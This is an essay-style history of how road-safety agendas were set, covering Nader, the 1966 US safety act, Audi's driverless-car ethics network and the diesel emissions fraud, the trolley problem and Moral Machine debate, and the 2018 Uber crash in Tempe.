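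President Harry Truman held a series of Highway Safety Conferences starting in 1946. The federal roads agency supplied most of the staff for the first, so these were government forums. But Nader traced their Action Program to an earlier plan by the foundation. Howard Pyle, who led the National Safety Council, a private safety organisation, replied that committees had worked on the program for many months and that both plans descended from the 1924 conference.

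The Federal Highway Administration's *Chapter 1* (2024) lists the seven points of the program as delegates revised it in 1949: uniform traffic laws, accident records, school lessons, law enforcement, road engineering, driver licensing and public information. Vehicle inspection appeared under licensing, and none of the points dealt with car design. Supporters called this approach the "three E's": enforcement, education and engineering. Nader complained that enforcement and education were directed at the motorist, and engineering at the highway.

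The industry's influence was more direct in the President's Committee for Traffic Safety. President Dwight Eisenhower created it in 1954 with a letter to the head of General Motors (GM). By Nader's account, its two top officials worked in government offices and gave instructions to civil servants, while the foundation and an insurers' group paid most of their salaries. When car makers later helped to fund the Health Effects Institute, they accepted a separation between sponsor and agenda that the committee had lacked. Nader quotes William Bethea, the committee's executive director until 1961, as saying that members "never want to talk about the vehicle, which is the primary bugaboo". This is unusually direct testimony that the committee kept an issue off its agenda, but Bethea had left in frustration and Nader was hostile to the committee.

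These campaigns moralised ordinary conduct, such as crossing in the middle of a block or driving too fast, rather than exotic dilemmas. Some speakers complained that road deaths weren't vivid enough. President Calvin Coolidge told the 1924 conference that people would shudder if the same deaths happened in one calamity, and Truman said in 1947 that the challenge was "no less urgent because it is less spectacular". The conferences tried to draw attention to a mundane harm and probably succeeded, but their framing narrowed the range of causes and remedies. Car makers therefore narrowed the agenda without relying on vividness, which is only one way to do so.

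### The second collision

When a car hits something and stops, the people inside keep moving until they hit the steering column, the dashboard or the windscreen. Safety engineers call this the second collision. How badly people are hurt depends largely on what they hit and how much it gives way, so a manufacturer can reduce injuries without knowing who caused the crash.

By the 1950s, researchers had worked out many ways to reduce crash injuries. The insurer Liberty Mutual spent $250,000 over ten years on a project with the Cornell Aeronautical Laboratory that produced two experimental "survival cars". The second, in 1961, had 24 major design features, including a rollover bar and a safer steering assembly. Ford advertised safety features on its 1956 models, then dropped the campaign. People in the industry concluded that safety didn't sell, although Nader cited figures Ford had released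 showing that the features attracted buyers.

Kenneth Roberts, an Alabama congressman, gave physicians and engineers their first public forum on the subject. In 1964 he finally got a law passed requiring safety devices in cars that the federal government bought. John Gordon, GM's president, had told a national safety meeting in 1961 that "diversionary forces", meaning people who wanted crashworthy cars, were undermining progress. In effect, he was turning the displacement charge on the industry's critics by accusing them of drawing attention away from drivers.

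Other critics came from public health and government. *A Moment in Time* (Weingroff, 2021) describes a 1959 article, "Epidemic on the Highways," in which Daniel Patrick Moynihan, later an assistant labor secretary, argued that people already knew how to make cars safer. William Haddon, a physician with public health experience, advised the Commerce Department on road safety. Moynihan hired Nader as a part-time consultant in 1964, and Nader wrote a government report that hardly anyone noticed. Nader's book came out in November 1965, eight months after Senator Abraham Ribicoff had opened hearings on the federal role in traffic safety.

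Nader told the senators in February 1966 that even careless or drunk drivers, and the innocent people they hit, needed a crashworthy car as a "second line of defense". By then GM had hired private detectives to find material that would discredit him. When the committee's staff director heard that two men had followed Nader into a Senate building, he told Ribicoff, "I think a strong auto safety bill has been passed." In March GM's president, James Roche, apologised at a televised hearing, and Nader's book became a bestseller.

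The spy scandal was a vivid story, and it helped win attention for steering columns and door latches, but it did not put them on the agenda by itself. President Lyndon Johnson had promised road safety legislation in January and sent his proposals to Congress on 2 March, before Roche's apology. The scandal more likely helped strengthen the bill. The Senate passed its version 76 to 0, and Johnson signed the National Traffic and Motor Vehicle Safety Act on 9 September 1966. The act gave the federal government power to set safety standards for new cars, starting with the 1968 models. Johnson put Haddon in charge.

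### Did the campaigns save lives?

Defenders of the older programmes had a reasonable case. Drivers do cause crashes by speeding, drinking and not looking, and a wider road or a guard rail can prevent a death whoever is at fault. The National Safety Council rejected Nader's suggestion that industry money had kept it quiet about cars. It said the industry provided about 6 per cent of its income, and it listed statements it had made about vehicle safety going back to 1924. It added that Nader had neglected whether people wore their seat belts, which was a fair point, since much of the benefit of a safer interior depends on belt use.

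The two sides also disagreed about how to measure progress.

| | 1940 | 1964 |
|---|---|---|
| Deaths per 100 million vehicle miles | 11.4 | 5.7 |
| Deaths per 100,000 people | 26.1 | 24.9 |

The council preferred to measure deaths per vehicle mile, while Nader preferred deaths per person. Both measures are correct. Dividing deaths per person by deaths per vehicle mile shows that travel rose from about 2,300 vehicle miles per person to about 4,400. Each mile became half as dangerous, but people drove nearly twice as far. Deaths per vehicle mile is the fairer test of a safety programme, because the programmes were not trying to stop people from driving, though deaths per person shows how much harm remained.

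Neither can show what the programmes achieved. Truman estimated that 6,500 or more lives were saved in 1946 and gave the first conference most of the credit. But he said the death rate began to fall in May 1946, the month the conference met, which was too soon for new laws or school courses to have had much effect. Only two more states had passed driver-licensing laws by the following summer. Nader said nobody had published a comparison of towns that adopted the Action Program with towns that did not. The council replied that research supported the engineering section well, but that education and public information needed more study.

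The evidence for saving lives is therefore strongest for road engineering and weakest for blaming drivers. A federal analysis in 1965 found that almost entirely different drivers had accidents each year, so removing the repeat offenders would hardly have changed the next year's total. Heitmann notes in *Automobile Safety* that some critics in the early twenty-first century still held that safer cars had done little and that driver behaviour was the real cause of accidents.

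In *Four Paradigms* (2015), Norton warns against judging road safety in one era by the standards of another. It would be unfair to expect the 1924 delegates to produce a theory of crash injury, since their successors admitted in 1926 that they barely knew what caused accidents. That defense is much weaker for 1961, when Gordon dismissed crashworthy cars as wishful thinking even though an insurance company was already on its second prototype of one.

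## Audi's expert network on the ethics of driverless cars, 2015 to 2021

For decades car makers had told the public that careless drivers caused most crashes. In a self-driving car, the manufacturer's software makes many of the decisions a driver would otherwise make. In 2015 Audi, part of Germany's Volkswagen group, set up a network of outside experts called "beyond" to discuss the ethical and legal implications of this change. The company later renamed it &Audi.

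In September of the same year, Volkswagen admitted that it had rigged the software in its diesel cars to cheat emissions tests. This makes Audi an attractive case for critics of industry ethics forums. The company invited philosophers to discuss how a future car should behave in a crash while the group's existing cars were emitting more pollution than the law allowed. The published record supports part of that criticism, but less than the dates alone might suggest.

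### What Audi wanted from its experts

Audi was fairly open about its aims. According to *The 2021 “SocAIty” study* (2021), an Audi press release, the company wanted people from different fields to discuss AI and driverless cars. It also wanted to support "positive acceptance" of new technology and set appropriate expectations for it. Audi says on the initiative's web page that it connects "international opinion leaders" with other key people in AI. ARISE, the tobacco-funded group, had aimed at almost the same audience. But Audi put its own name on the work, so readers could take into account the company's interest in selling the cars.

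That interest was growing. *Why Audi Created a New Business Devoted to Self-Driving Tech* (Korosec, March 2017) reported that Audi had started a subsidiary to develop self-driving technology for the whole Volkswagen group.

The network covered the social effects of AI in cars and in working life. Audiblog's *Audi CEO Stadler speaks at UN congress in Geneva about artificial intelligence*, a company text from June 2017, lists philosophers, psychologists, lawyers, computer scientists and start-up entrepreneurs among the guests at its first events. The network was closer to an event series than to an advisory council, since nothing in Audi's descriptions suggests that these people could act on their own initiative or had to give the company formal advice.

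### Two days in Ingolstadt

On 27 and 28 April 2017, Audi held a workshop in its home city of Ingolstadt on the ethical, legal and social aspects of autonomous driving. Audi's photographs show Bryant Walker Smith, an American law professor; Iyad Rahwan of the MIT Media Lab; the psychologist Azim Shariff; Kate Darling, who studies how people relate to robots; and Jean-François Bonnefon of the Toulouse School of Economics. The Oxford philosopher Luciano Floridi is not in these photographs, but according to Audiblog he attended a workshop on the same subject with Rahwan, Darling and Walker Smith, presumably this one.

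Rahwan, Bonnefon and Shariff helped create the Moral Machine, an online experiment that asks people whom a driverless car should spare. Half of these six guests had therefore worked on the kind of dilemma that critics complain about, and the subject very likely came up. Their research was also the best known on the ethics of driverless cars at the time, which could explain why they were invited. Walker Smith worked on regulation and liability, which are among the more mundane topics in the field.

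Audi's public record of the workshop seems to consist of captioned photographs and a few sentences. Outsiders cannot tell from these how much time the participants spent on dilemmas and how much on, say, software testing.

### Stadler's speech and AI4People

Audi's chief executive, Rupert Stadler, presented the network to a wider audience on 7 June 2017 at the first AI for Good Global Summit in Geneva. The United Nations' telecommunications agency and the XPRIZE Foundation organised the event.

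The company's account of the speech opens with the unavoidable accident. Stadler said that people expect the car to make a decision, but that a dilemma "cannot be solved either by a human or by a machine". He was using the dilemma to lower expectations. If no human driver could find the right answer, it would be unreasonable to demand one from software. The argument is sensible, but it is also convenient for a company that may have to answer for what the software does. He also asked who is liable after a crash, said the car industry could not settle these matters alone, and spent part of the speech on the future of factory work.

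Audi said its next step would be to involve "further multipliers", a marketing term for people who pass a message on. But the German government was already considering the dilemma. A government ethics commission published 20 rules for automated driving the same month, and one of its working groups dealt with unavoidable harm. Audi was probably following this discussion at least as much as leading it.

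The network's clearest route to policymakers was AI4People, a European forum on AI ethics that brought together companies, academics, officials and civil society groups. Audi contributed expertise from its "beyond" network. The company reported that Floridi had founded the forum with the Atomium institute, a European body for science, media and democracy. Floridi also chaired the forum's scientific committee. The forum presented a 20-point plan at the European Parliament in 2018, and a photograph from Audi (2018) shows Floridi there with the company's chief strategy officer, Roland Villinger. The forum then planned to set up a body to advise politicians on AI.

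Audi's later SocAIty study says the European Parliament launched AI4People. This may be an honest mistake, but it gives a forum with corporate participants a more official origin than it had. The plan covered subjects such as coordinating European research, so there is little sign here that dilemmas displaced other topics.

### The SocAIty study

Audi published the fullest record of the network's discussions, *Autonomous Driving on the Road to Social Acceptance*, in October 2021 as its SocAIty study. It draws on hour-long interviews with 19 experts, including Rahwan and Walker Smith.

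| Chapter | Pages | Main subjects |
|---|---|---|
| Law | 14 | Approval of vehicles, liability after a crash, differences between countries |
| Ethics | 17 | Ethical standards, road safety, trust in the machine |
| Data | 16 | Ownership of data, privacy and security, uses of data |

Three of the 19 participants worked for the Volkswagen group. The others included a former head of the US agency that investigates transport accidents, the head of car testing at Consumer Reports, a German transport official and an executive from a parts supplier. None came from an environmental group or from an organisation for pedestrians, cyclists or crash victims. Audi's communications department published the study, and the initiative's project manager was also its press contact. The quotations from named participants are therefore better evidence of what they thought than the many sentences about what "the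 experts" believe.

Most of the chapter on law is about ordinary administration. In Germany, a car's owner must compensate an injured person even if not at fault, and the manufacturer may be liable if the hardware or software was defective. Uta Klawitter, Audi's chief lawyer, argued that liability should not fall on one side alone. According to the accompanying text, putting all of it on companies could make them less willing to develop the technology. Owners would have to install safety updates and understand the limits of new functions.

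According to the chapter, most regulators lack the expertise and resources to approve automated cars, and some of the experts wanted companies to play a far greater role in regulation. Jessica Uguccioni, the lead lawyer on a review of automated vehicles for England and Wales, expected regulators to rely heavily on a safety case from the manufacturer. She said manufacturers "know their system much better than any regulator ever will". Walker Smith pointed to reputation and said regulators should ask, "Is this a company that we can trust?"

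The interviewees disagreed more about who should control the information a car collects. Torsten Gollewski, the supplier's executive, compared a driverless shuttle to a bus, whose passengers don't own the data on it. Sam Abuelsamid, an industry analyst, wanted companies to ask customers before sharing anything with third parties, and noted that about 96 per cent of users had refused when Apple asked them a similar question. The chapter recommends anonymous pools of data and security measures from the start of a car's design. It also suggests that companies more forcefully explain the benefits of sharing data, which fits the network's aim of winning acceptance.

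Only two of the ethics chapter's 17 pages are mainly about moral dilemmas. They include the sharpest criticism of the subject, from Christoph Lütge, who directed a Munich AI ethics institute started with a grant from Facebook. He thought asking whom a car should avoid hitting was a poor way to set the agenda, and that if people kept doing so, "we're not going to get very far". Audi repeated the remark in its press release, under a heading that contrasted accident avoidance with "artificial thought experiments".

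Lütge preferred to treat the problem as one of risk. A car that moves left to give a cyclist more room, for example, also moves closer to oncoming traffic. The goal of his research project, ANDRE, was to write software that would keep the total risk low and distribute the remaining risk fairly. He was recommending his own line of research, but it addresses adjustments that cars make on every journey, whereas a forced choice between two victims is rare.

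Audi put Lütge's objection in a press release, which it had no reason to do if it wanted to keep the public busy with trolley problems. The charge that industry forums promote dilemmas to hide ordinary failures therefore does not fit Audi's network well. The company may still have favoured dilemmas in 2017 and dropped them by 2021, since Stadler's 2017 speech gave them much more prominence.

The study has its own slant, towards acceptance of driverless cars. Six pages of the ethics chapter are about how to build trust in the machine, with one short passage on the danger of trusting it too much. In that passage, Deborah Hersman, the former accident investigator, says that people in highly automated cars get bored and take out their phones within a single ride. Elsewhere, the study describes Vision Zero, the goal of eliminating road deaths, as often an obstacle to introducing the technology.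 It does not mention the fatal Uber crash in Tempe.

The foreword also continues the old emphasis on careless people, attributing nine out of ten collisions to human error. A chart of German accidents puts drivers' share at 88.5 per cent, while the text beside it gives "over 85.5 percent". Technical defects and poor maintenance account for about 1 per cent. These figures cover cars driven by people, so they cannot show how many new errors the software would make. The industry's answer to human error had changed from educating and punishing road users in the 1920s to selling them driverless cars by 2021.

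Audi's 2019 survey of 21,000 people on three continents gives a rough idea of what the public worried about. Seventy per cent named loss of control as a critical aspect of autonomous driving, 66 per cent named unavoidable technical risks, 62 per cent ethical reservations and 61 per cent data security. After several years of publicity about dilemmas, many people still worried about technical failure, but the poll cannot show how they would have answered without that publicity.

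### The diesel fraud

The rigged software detected when a car was on a test bench and ran its exhaust controls fully. On the road it turned them down, so the car emitted far more nitrogen oxides, which irritate the lungs. Audi had developed some of the engines itself. *Volkswagen Loses Top Court Case Over Diesel Deal With Ex-CEO* (Insurance Journal, 2025) puts the cost to the group at more than €30 billion, and *German Courts Hand Down Rulings in Dieselgate Cases* (Kable, 2023) reports that Audi paid an €800 million fine in 2018.

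Police arrested Stadler in June 2018, a year after the Geneva speech. When prosecutors charged him in July 2019, they alleged that he had known about the manipulation by the end of September 2015 and had still let the company keep selling affected cars, according to DW's *Ex-Audi boss charged with fraud over 'Dieselgate'* (2019). In a later civil case, the Bundesgerichtshof dated the Volkswagen group's change of conduct to 22 September 2015 (*Urteil III ZR 205/20*, 2022), so Stadler's alleged misconduct continued after the group had supposedly reformed.

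Motor1's *Former Audi CEO Fined $1.2M, Gets Suspended Sentence For Dieselgate Role* says the former Audi CEO's trial began in 2020 and that he agreed to confess in May 2023 to avoid prison. According to BusinessLIVE (2023), his lawyer said he had not known of the manipulation but had recognised it as a possibility, and accepted that he should have taken more care. That June, a Munich court gave him a suspended sentence of one year and nine months and ordered him to pay €1.1 million, as DW's *Ex-Audi boss given suspended sentence in 'dieselgate' case* (2023) reported. English-language reports called the offence fraud by negligence. Moneycab describes it more exactly, as a failure to intervene when he could have.

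Stadler's lawyers then appealed, which surprised observers because he had confessed. According to Particle.news' *Germany’s Top Court Upholds Conviction of Ex-Audi Chief Stadler in Diesel Scandal*, the Federal Court of Justice found no legal errors and dismissed the appeal after nearly two and a half years, so the conviction is final.

### The car makers' own research on exhaust

In 2007 Volkswagen, Daimler, BMW and the parts maker Bosch founded another industry body, a research group on transport and health known by its German initials, EUGT. It paid for studies of traffic pollution, including exhaust, until the companies closed it in 2017. In one 2014 experiment, intended to show that modern diesels were clean, a laboratory in Albuquerque made ten monkeys breathe diluted exhaust from a Volkswagen Beetle. The car contained the cheating software, so it ran cleaner in the laboratory than it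 would have on the road.

The experiment caused an outcry when it became widely known in January 2018. EUGT resembles the tobacco industry's Center for Indoor Air Research much more closely than Audi's network does, because the companies behind it were funding research on a harm that their own products caused. EUGT did not keep exhaust from being discussed, but it could supply reassuring findings once the subject came up. Nothing in the published record connects EUGT to the Ingolstadt workshop.

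### What the programme left out

The subjects that Audi published for its network include neither the diesel fraud nor corporate compliance. The SocAIty study mentions climate protection and lower carbon dioxide emissions, but only as goals that new technology could serve. Its interviewees included Hiltrud Werner, Volkswagen's board member for integrity and legal affairs, whose quoted remarks are about safety, trust and human values. Audi does discuss compliance, including a board policy on the responsible use of AI, on a separate corporate page.

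Much of this silence is unremarkable, since a forum on driverless cars has no general duty to discuss exhaust. But the diesel affair was directly relevant to the law chapter, as a recent and very expensive example of a car maker writing software that behaved one way in an official test and another way on the road. Anyone proposing that regulators should rely on manufacturers' own evidence had good reason to mention it, and Walker Smith's question about trust was an obvious place to do so. The omission mattered more to the argument than anything the study said about trolley problems. Readers cannot tell from the finished text whether an interviewee raised the case and an editor removed it, or whether nobody thought of it.

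The timing does not show that Audi created the network to distract people from the fraud. Audi's descriptions of the network give the year it was founded but not the month. In June 2017 the company said it had built the network "in the last two years", and in September 2021 it said it had launched the initiative six years earlier (Audi, 2021). These approximate dates could place the founding before or after the fraud became public. Even an exact date would not establish Audi's motive, because some people at the company knew about the software before the public did, and a company developing driverless cars had ordinary reasons to consult experts on them. No planning documents like the ones that exposed Rylander's symposia seem to be public.

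If the aim was to distract the public from the affair, it failed. The court cases would have continued regardless of press coverage, but the press has kept covering the affair too. Fortune (2025) covered the conviction of four former Volkswagen managers in May 2025. That September, Germany's highest civil court questioned a 2021 settlement between Volkswagen and its former executives, because shareholders had not been able to ask about the men's assets before approving it. ntv's *Gericht kippt VW-Vergleich mit Ex-Audi-Chef Stadler* (2026) reports that a court in Celle declared the approval of Stadler's part invalid in October 2026. He had agreed to pay €4.1 million towards damage that Abendzeitung's *Gericht kippt Volkswagens Deal mit früherem Audi-Chef* (2026) puts at about €300 million.

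## The trolley problem and the crashes that happened

Three of the guests at Audi's 2017 workshop had helped to create the Moral Machine, but the debate they belonged to extended well beyond Audi's network. From about 2015, journalists, philosophers and a German government commission all asked whom a driverless car should hit if it could not avoid hitting someone. In the same years, automated cars began to kill people, and investigators worked out why. Driverless cars are the case in which vivid dilemmas are most likely to have drawn attention away from mundane systemic failures.

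### From the tracks to the road

The philosopher Philippa Foot popularised the trolley problem in 1967. In one variant, the only way to save five people on the track is to push a large man off a footbridge into the trolley's path. Many people would divert the trolley but would not push the man, although both choices kill one person to save five, and philosophers have argued for decades about why. People debating cars mostly ignored that puzzle and borrowed only the forced choice between victims.

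The comparison between driverless cars and the trolley problem predates the cars. *Ethical Accident Algorithms for Autonomous Vehicles and the Trolley Problem* (Nyholm, 2023) traces it to 1996, when the philosopher Frances Kamm imagined a self-driving ambulance whose programmers had to decide in advance whether it could ever run over pedestrians to get a dying patient to hospital sooner. In 2009 Wendell Wallach and Colin Allen suggested that driverless trains might face trolley cases, and in 2015 Patrick Lin wrote that driverless cars could bring the thought experiment into the real world. A driver who swerves has no time to think, whereas a manufacturer has months, so a swerve written into software looks much more like a deliberate decision.

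Martinho, Herber and colleagues (2021), in *Ethical issues in focus by the autonomous vehicles industry*, set out the usual argument for programming driverless cars with a moral rule for crashes. Driverless cars ought to save lives, but they will not prevent every crash. Some crashes will require a difficult moral choice like the one in the trolley problem. There is a best rule for making these choices, and engineers can program it, so they should. Scholars' disagreements are mostly about whether these choices really resemble the trolley problem and what the rule should be.

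### Forty million decisions

The Moral Machine went online in June 2016. It shows visitors a car whose brakes have failed and asks them whether it should stay on course or swerve. Each option kills one to five characters and spares the others. *The Moral Machine experiment* (Awad, Dsouza and colleagues, 2018) reported 39.61 million decisions by more than two million people in 233 countries and territories.

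Visitors saw 13 dilemmas in a session, 12 of them drawn from about 26 million possibilities. The site varied nine factors: species, number of characters, age, sex, fitness, social status, whether the victims were passengers or pedestrians, whether pedestrians were crossing legally, and whether the car had to swerve. For each factor, the researchers calculated how much it changed a character's chance of being spared, averaged over the other factors. The figure for age was 0.49, which means that when one group was young and the other old, the young had about a 75% chance of being spared and the old about 25%.

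The strongest preferences were for sparing humans over pets, more lives over fewer, and the young over the old. Respondents also favoured women, fit people and people of high status, but less strongly. The preference for the young was much weaker in a group of mostly Asian and Islamic countries, and stronger in a group of mostly Latin American ones. Almost 493,000 visitors also answered questions about their age, income, politics and other characteristics, none of which reversed a preference.

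Awad and colleagues cautioned that their visitors had chosen to take part and so did not represent their countries, and that policymakers should not treat the results as the final word. They also admitted that it was technologically unrealistic for a car to know for certain who everybody was and who would die. They did not claim that dilemmas would be common, but argued that society had to agree on the rules beforehand however rare the cases were. That is a reasonable argument for studying dilemmas, but it does not show that they should be studied first.

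The paper's acknowledgements do not mention car makers. Four of its authors, all at the MIT Media Lab, thanked the Ethics and Governance of Artificial Intelligence Fund, and Jean-François Bonnefon thanked a French research institute. Omidyar Network's *MIT Media Lab and Harvard's Berkman Klein Center to be anchor institutions* announced the $27 million fund in January 2017. According to GeekWire, the LinkedIn co-founder Reid Hoffman and Omidyar Network gave $10 million each, the Knight Foundation gave $5 million, and two other donors gave $1 million each. Some of this was technology money, but the website had already been running for seven months when the donors announced the fund. The first grants, which MIT Media Lab's *AI for the public interest fund to explore bias in criminal justice* put at $7.6 million, covered bias in the courts as well as driverless cars.

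Researchers still use the Moral Machine experiment, although the excitement about driverless cars has faded. *Moral Dilemmas for Moral Machines* (2022) notes that Edmond Awad described its purpose as purely descriptive, and criticises researchers who treat its results as a benchmark for correct behaviour. Others have since tested language models on its scenarios, as in *Exploring Persona-dependent LLM Alignment for the Moral Machine Experiment* (2025). *Auditing LLM-Governed Social Robots with Culture-Specific Moral Gradients* (2026) adapts three of the scenarios to robots that face non-fatal choices. Japan scores 0.00 on its scale for sparing the larger group because its preference was the weakest among the 117 countries ranked, not because it had none.

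### The German commission

Germany's transport minister appointed an Ethics Commission on Automated and Connected Driving, which first met in September 2016 and published its report in June 2017. Udo Di Fabio, a former constitutional court judge, chaired it. Two of its 14 members were car company executives, Renata Jungo Brüngger of Daimler's management board and Ulrich Eichhorn, Volkswagen's head of research and development. The others included lawyers, philosophers, engineers, a Catholic bishop, the head of the national motoring club and the chairman of the federation of consumer organisations. The commission also heard from the German car makers' association and test-drove manufacturers' experimental vehicles. The industry had a good deal of access, but the government convened the commission and set its task.

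Rules 7 to 9 deal most directly with unavoidable harm. A car must accept damage to property or animals if this prevents injury to people. It must not distinguish between victims by age, sex or physical or mental condition, which conflicts with one of the strongest preferences the Moral Machine found. The commission thought programming a car to reduce the number of injuries might be justifiable, but it prohibited offsetting one victim against another.

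Those last two positions look hard to reconcile, so the commission compared programming with vaccination. A compulsory vaccine may harm a few people, but nobody knows beforehand whom, and it lowers the risk for everyone. Similarly, software that minimises casualties could be in every road user's interest if it reduces each person's risk equally. The commission still considered it wrong to deliberately kill an identified bystander to save several others. Its members could not agree about cases in which several people were already in imminent danger, and they asked for more research.

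The commission also concluded that no one could standardise genuine dilemmas or program a car to resolve them in a way beyond ethical question. It wanted engineers to prevent critical situations from arising, and it suggested an independent public agency to learn from accidents. Most of the 20 rules concern licensing, liability, data, hacking and the handover of control between car and driver. Only one of the commission's five working groups was devoted to unavoidable harm.

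People who publicised the report were less restrained. TUM's *World's first ethical guidelines for automated driving*, a university interview with commission member Christoph Lütge, opens with the question of whether a car should hit a child or an older person. According to Traffic Technology Today, the German cabinet adopted an action plan to put the report into effect, so the mundane rules reached the government regardless of the headlines.

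### Counting the attention

Martinho and colleagues provide the best figures on attention. They searched two databases for work on driverless cars and ethics or morality and found 238 relevant articles, more than half of which referred to the trolley problem. They then read 86 documents from 29 companies with permits to test driverless cars in California, and checked their reading with a keyword search. None of the documents discussed the kind of trolley case that philosophers write about.

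| | Scholarly articles | Company documents |
|---|---|---|
| Number examined | 238 | 86, from 29 companies |
| Trolley problem | Mentioned in more than half | Not addressed, apart from indirect allusions |
| Leading ethical subject | Safety and cybersecurity, mainly in extreme situations | Safety and cybersecurity, in ordinary and extreme situations |

The contrast is striking, but both sources have limits. An article may mention the trolley problem only to dismiss it. The search terms also selected papers about ethics, so an engineering paper on detecting pedestrians at night would probably not be among the 238. Of the 66 permit holders, 37 contributed no company documents. The rest wrote theirs for investors, customers and regulators, and what they chose to publish may differ from what their engineers talked about.

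The delivery company Nuro came closest to an exception. It wrote that its vehicles could put people's safety ahead of their contents in an unavoidable collision. This is an easy promise to make because the vehicles carry goods such as groceries, not passengers. Intel claimed that cars using its safety model would always brake in time for a pedestrian unless the person was running "super-humanly fast". Companies mostly turned ethical questions into technical ones they could offer to solve, and the documents did not address fairness or hidden costs.

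Nobody seems to have published a comparable count of news stories. Nyholm lists headlines from 2015 to 2019 that he says trace a "hype cycle", beginning with a *Washington Post* article on the "creepy" trolley problem and ending with experts who thought such dilemmas should not influence policy. He chose them as illustrations, so we can't tell from them how many such stories there were or what share of coverage these stories made up. The Moral Machine did get plenty of publicity. Rahwan, in *Moral Machine*, lists 16 outlets that covered the 2018 paper, including the BBC and *The New Yorker*.

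### Why companies kept quiet

In October 2016, Christoph von Hugo, Mercedes-Benz's manager of driver assistance systems, answered the question while speaking to *Car and Driver* at the Paris Motor Show. He said that if a car could be sure of saving only one person, it should "save the one in the car" (Fortune, 2016). Car makers had avoided the subject until then, according to *Car and Driver* (cited in WGBH, 2016).

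His reasoning was mainly about uncertainty. If a car sacrificed its occupants, no one could know what would happen next to the people this was meant to save, so the car should protect those it had the best chance of protecting. But the headlines, including Brown's *Mercedes's Self-Driving Cars Will Kill Pedestrians Over Drivers*, were about killing pedestrians. Within about a week Mercedes had retreated. Jalopnik's *Now Mercedes Says Its Driverless Cars Won't Run Over Pedestrians* reports that the company now considered favoring occupants over pedestrians unacceptable and illegal.

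Any other answer would also have drawn objections. Martinho and colleagues describe surveys in which people approved of cars that would sacrifice a passenger to save more lives, and wanted others to buy them, but preferred to ride in cars that protected their passengers above all else. A company therefore risks alarming either its customers or everybody else on the road. It may also face legal trouble, since a court could treat a programmed swerve towards someone as intentional.

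In *All things equal*, Milford, Malgir and colleagues (2025) put two forced choices to 46 people who design, deploy or regulate automated vehicles or work in related fields. Seventeen appealed to saving the greater number, and ten stressed obeying the rules of the road. One worried that neither outcome was good "for the company". Six gave answers that the researchers considered evasive, but some of those answers seem sensible. One expert objected that the car would have more than two options, and another that braking and steering are continuous. Many critics of the trolley problem make the same objections.

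### The case for mundane ethics

Johannes Himmelreich, a philosopher who worked with engineers at Stanford, wrote in The Conversation that he had expected their laboratory meetings to be about whose life a car should save. To his surprise, they were about how a car should approach a crosswalk, which he came to think was the harder problem. A car going faster than walking pace cannot always stop for a child who runs out at the last second, but nobody wants all traffic to move at walking pace. Somebody has to decide how much risk to pedestrians is acceptable to get people where they are going.

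That decision matters more in software because it applies to a whole fleet. If every car accelerated slightly harder, it could make a large difference to pollution, even though one car doing so would make none. Engineers can't avoid the question by copying human drivers either. Himmelreich cites research in Portland, where twice as many cars passed black pedestrians waiting to cross as passed white ones.

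Roff (2018), in *The folly of trolleys*, starts from the mathematics. She expects driverless cars to use something like a partially observed Markov decision process, a model for acting on incomplete information. The surroundings are in one of a set of states, S = {s₁, …, sₙ}, and the car can take one of a set of actions, A = {a₁, …, aₖ}. The car cannot observe the state fully, so its software keeps a belief, which is a probability for each state, and updates it as new sensor readings arrive. A policy links each belief to an action. In standard notation, the best policy is the one that maximises the expected value of

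r₀ + γr₁ + γ²r₂ + …

where rₜ is the reward at step t and γ, a number between 0 and 1, makes later rewards count for less.

The person in the trolley problem makes one choice and knows the result, whereas the software in Roff's account makes a long series of choices and is never certain of their consequences. The software also learns from repetition, so engineers would have to train it on hundreds or thousands of simulated dilemmas, after first deciding which answers were right, which mathematics cannot settle. Roff would rather ask who chose the software's rewards and what they left out. Her objection is stronger against programming a Moral Machine result directly into a car than against using a simple case to work out which values the rewards ought to reflect.

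Lundgren (2020), in *Safety requirements vs. crashing ethically*, argues that the most urgent policy question is how safe a driverless car must be and how to measure this. Counting crashes isn't enough, because a design with more of them can be the better one. A roundabout, for example, normally has more accidents than an ordinary intersection but fewer serious ones. Lundgren also points out that examples in which a car must choose between an eight-year-old girl and an 80-year-old woman assume that it can identify both instantly. An engineer he quotes said that a car facing such a choice would usually have "made a mistake a couple of seconds earlier".

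The defenders have some good replies. Geoff Keeling argues that conclusions from simple cases can still apply to real crashes, even though real crashes involve risk, and that such cases can help establish what a car ought to do before anyone works out how to program it. Lundgren answers that imposing a risk on someone is itself a moral problem, which examples with known outcomes leave out. In 2019 Bonnefon, Azim Shariff and Iyad Rahwan, three of the Moral Machine's creators, moved to a more defensible position. As Martinho and colleagues summarise it, cars will have to decide who bears marginally more risk, even if they never choose a victim. This is close to the crosswalk problem and to Lütge's example of the car that gives a cyclist more room.

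Nyholm thinks comparing trolley cases with real crashes is almost certain to be useful, because even finding where the comparison fails helps clarify what matters about the crashes. He may be right, but a useful comparison can still get more attention than it deserves.

Some evidence also suggests that people care less about dilemmas than the surveys imply. *Trolleys, crashes, and perception* mentions a study in which participants preferred the car to stay in its lane and make an emergency stop, whether or not this produced the best result. The Moral Machine did not offer this option because the brakes had failed in its scenarios.

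### Tempe, 18 March 2018

An Uber test car hit and killed Elaine Herzberg as she pushed a bicycle across a wide road at night in Tempe, Arizona. She was the first pedestrian to die in a collision with a self-driving car. The National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB), the US agency that investigates transport accidents, spent 20 months on the case and reconstructed what the software did in the last few seconds before the crash.

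| Seconds before impact | What happened |
|---|---|
| 5.6 | Radar detected Herzberg, and the software classified her as a vehicle |
| 5.2 to 2.7 | The classification switched repeatedly between "vehicle" and "other" |
| 2.6 | The software classified her as a bicycle |
| 1.5 | It classified her as "other" and planned to steer around her |
| 1.2 | It classified her as a bicycle again, directly in the car's path, and a one-second delay began |
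| 0.2 | The delay ended, an alarm sounded and the car began to slow gently |
| 0 | The car hit her at about 39 miles per hour |

Each time the classification changed, the software stopped using her earlier positions to predict where she would go next. It therefore kept treating her as something standing still or travelling along a lane, although she was steadily crossing the road. It never classified her as a pedestrian, because Uber's engineers had not designed it to expect pedestrians away from a crosswalk. Participants in the Moral Machine judge whether a jaywalker deserves less protection than someone who crosses legally, but Uber's software did not account for jaywalkers.

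Uber had added the one-second delay to stop the car from braking violently at false alarms, and relied on the human operator to react in the meantime. After the delay, the software would brake hard only if this could still prevent the collision. If not, it sounded an alarm and slowed gradually. Braking hard to reduce the force of the impact might have saved Herzberg's life, but the engineers had not programmed the car to do that.

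The car, a Volvo, came with its own automatic emergency braking, which Uber disabled whenever its self-driving system was in control. Volvo later simulated 20 variations of the crash with the emergency braking switched on. The car avoided Herzberg in 17 of them and hit her at less than 10 miles per hour in the other three.

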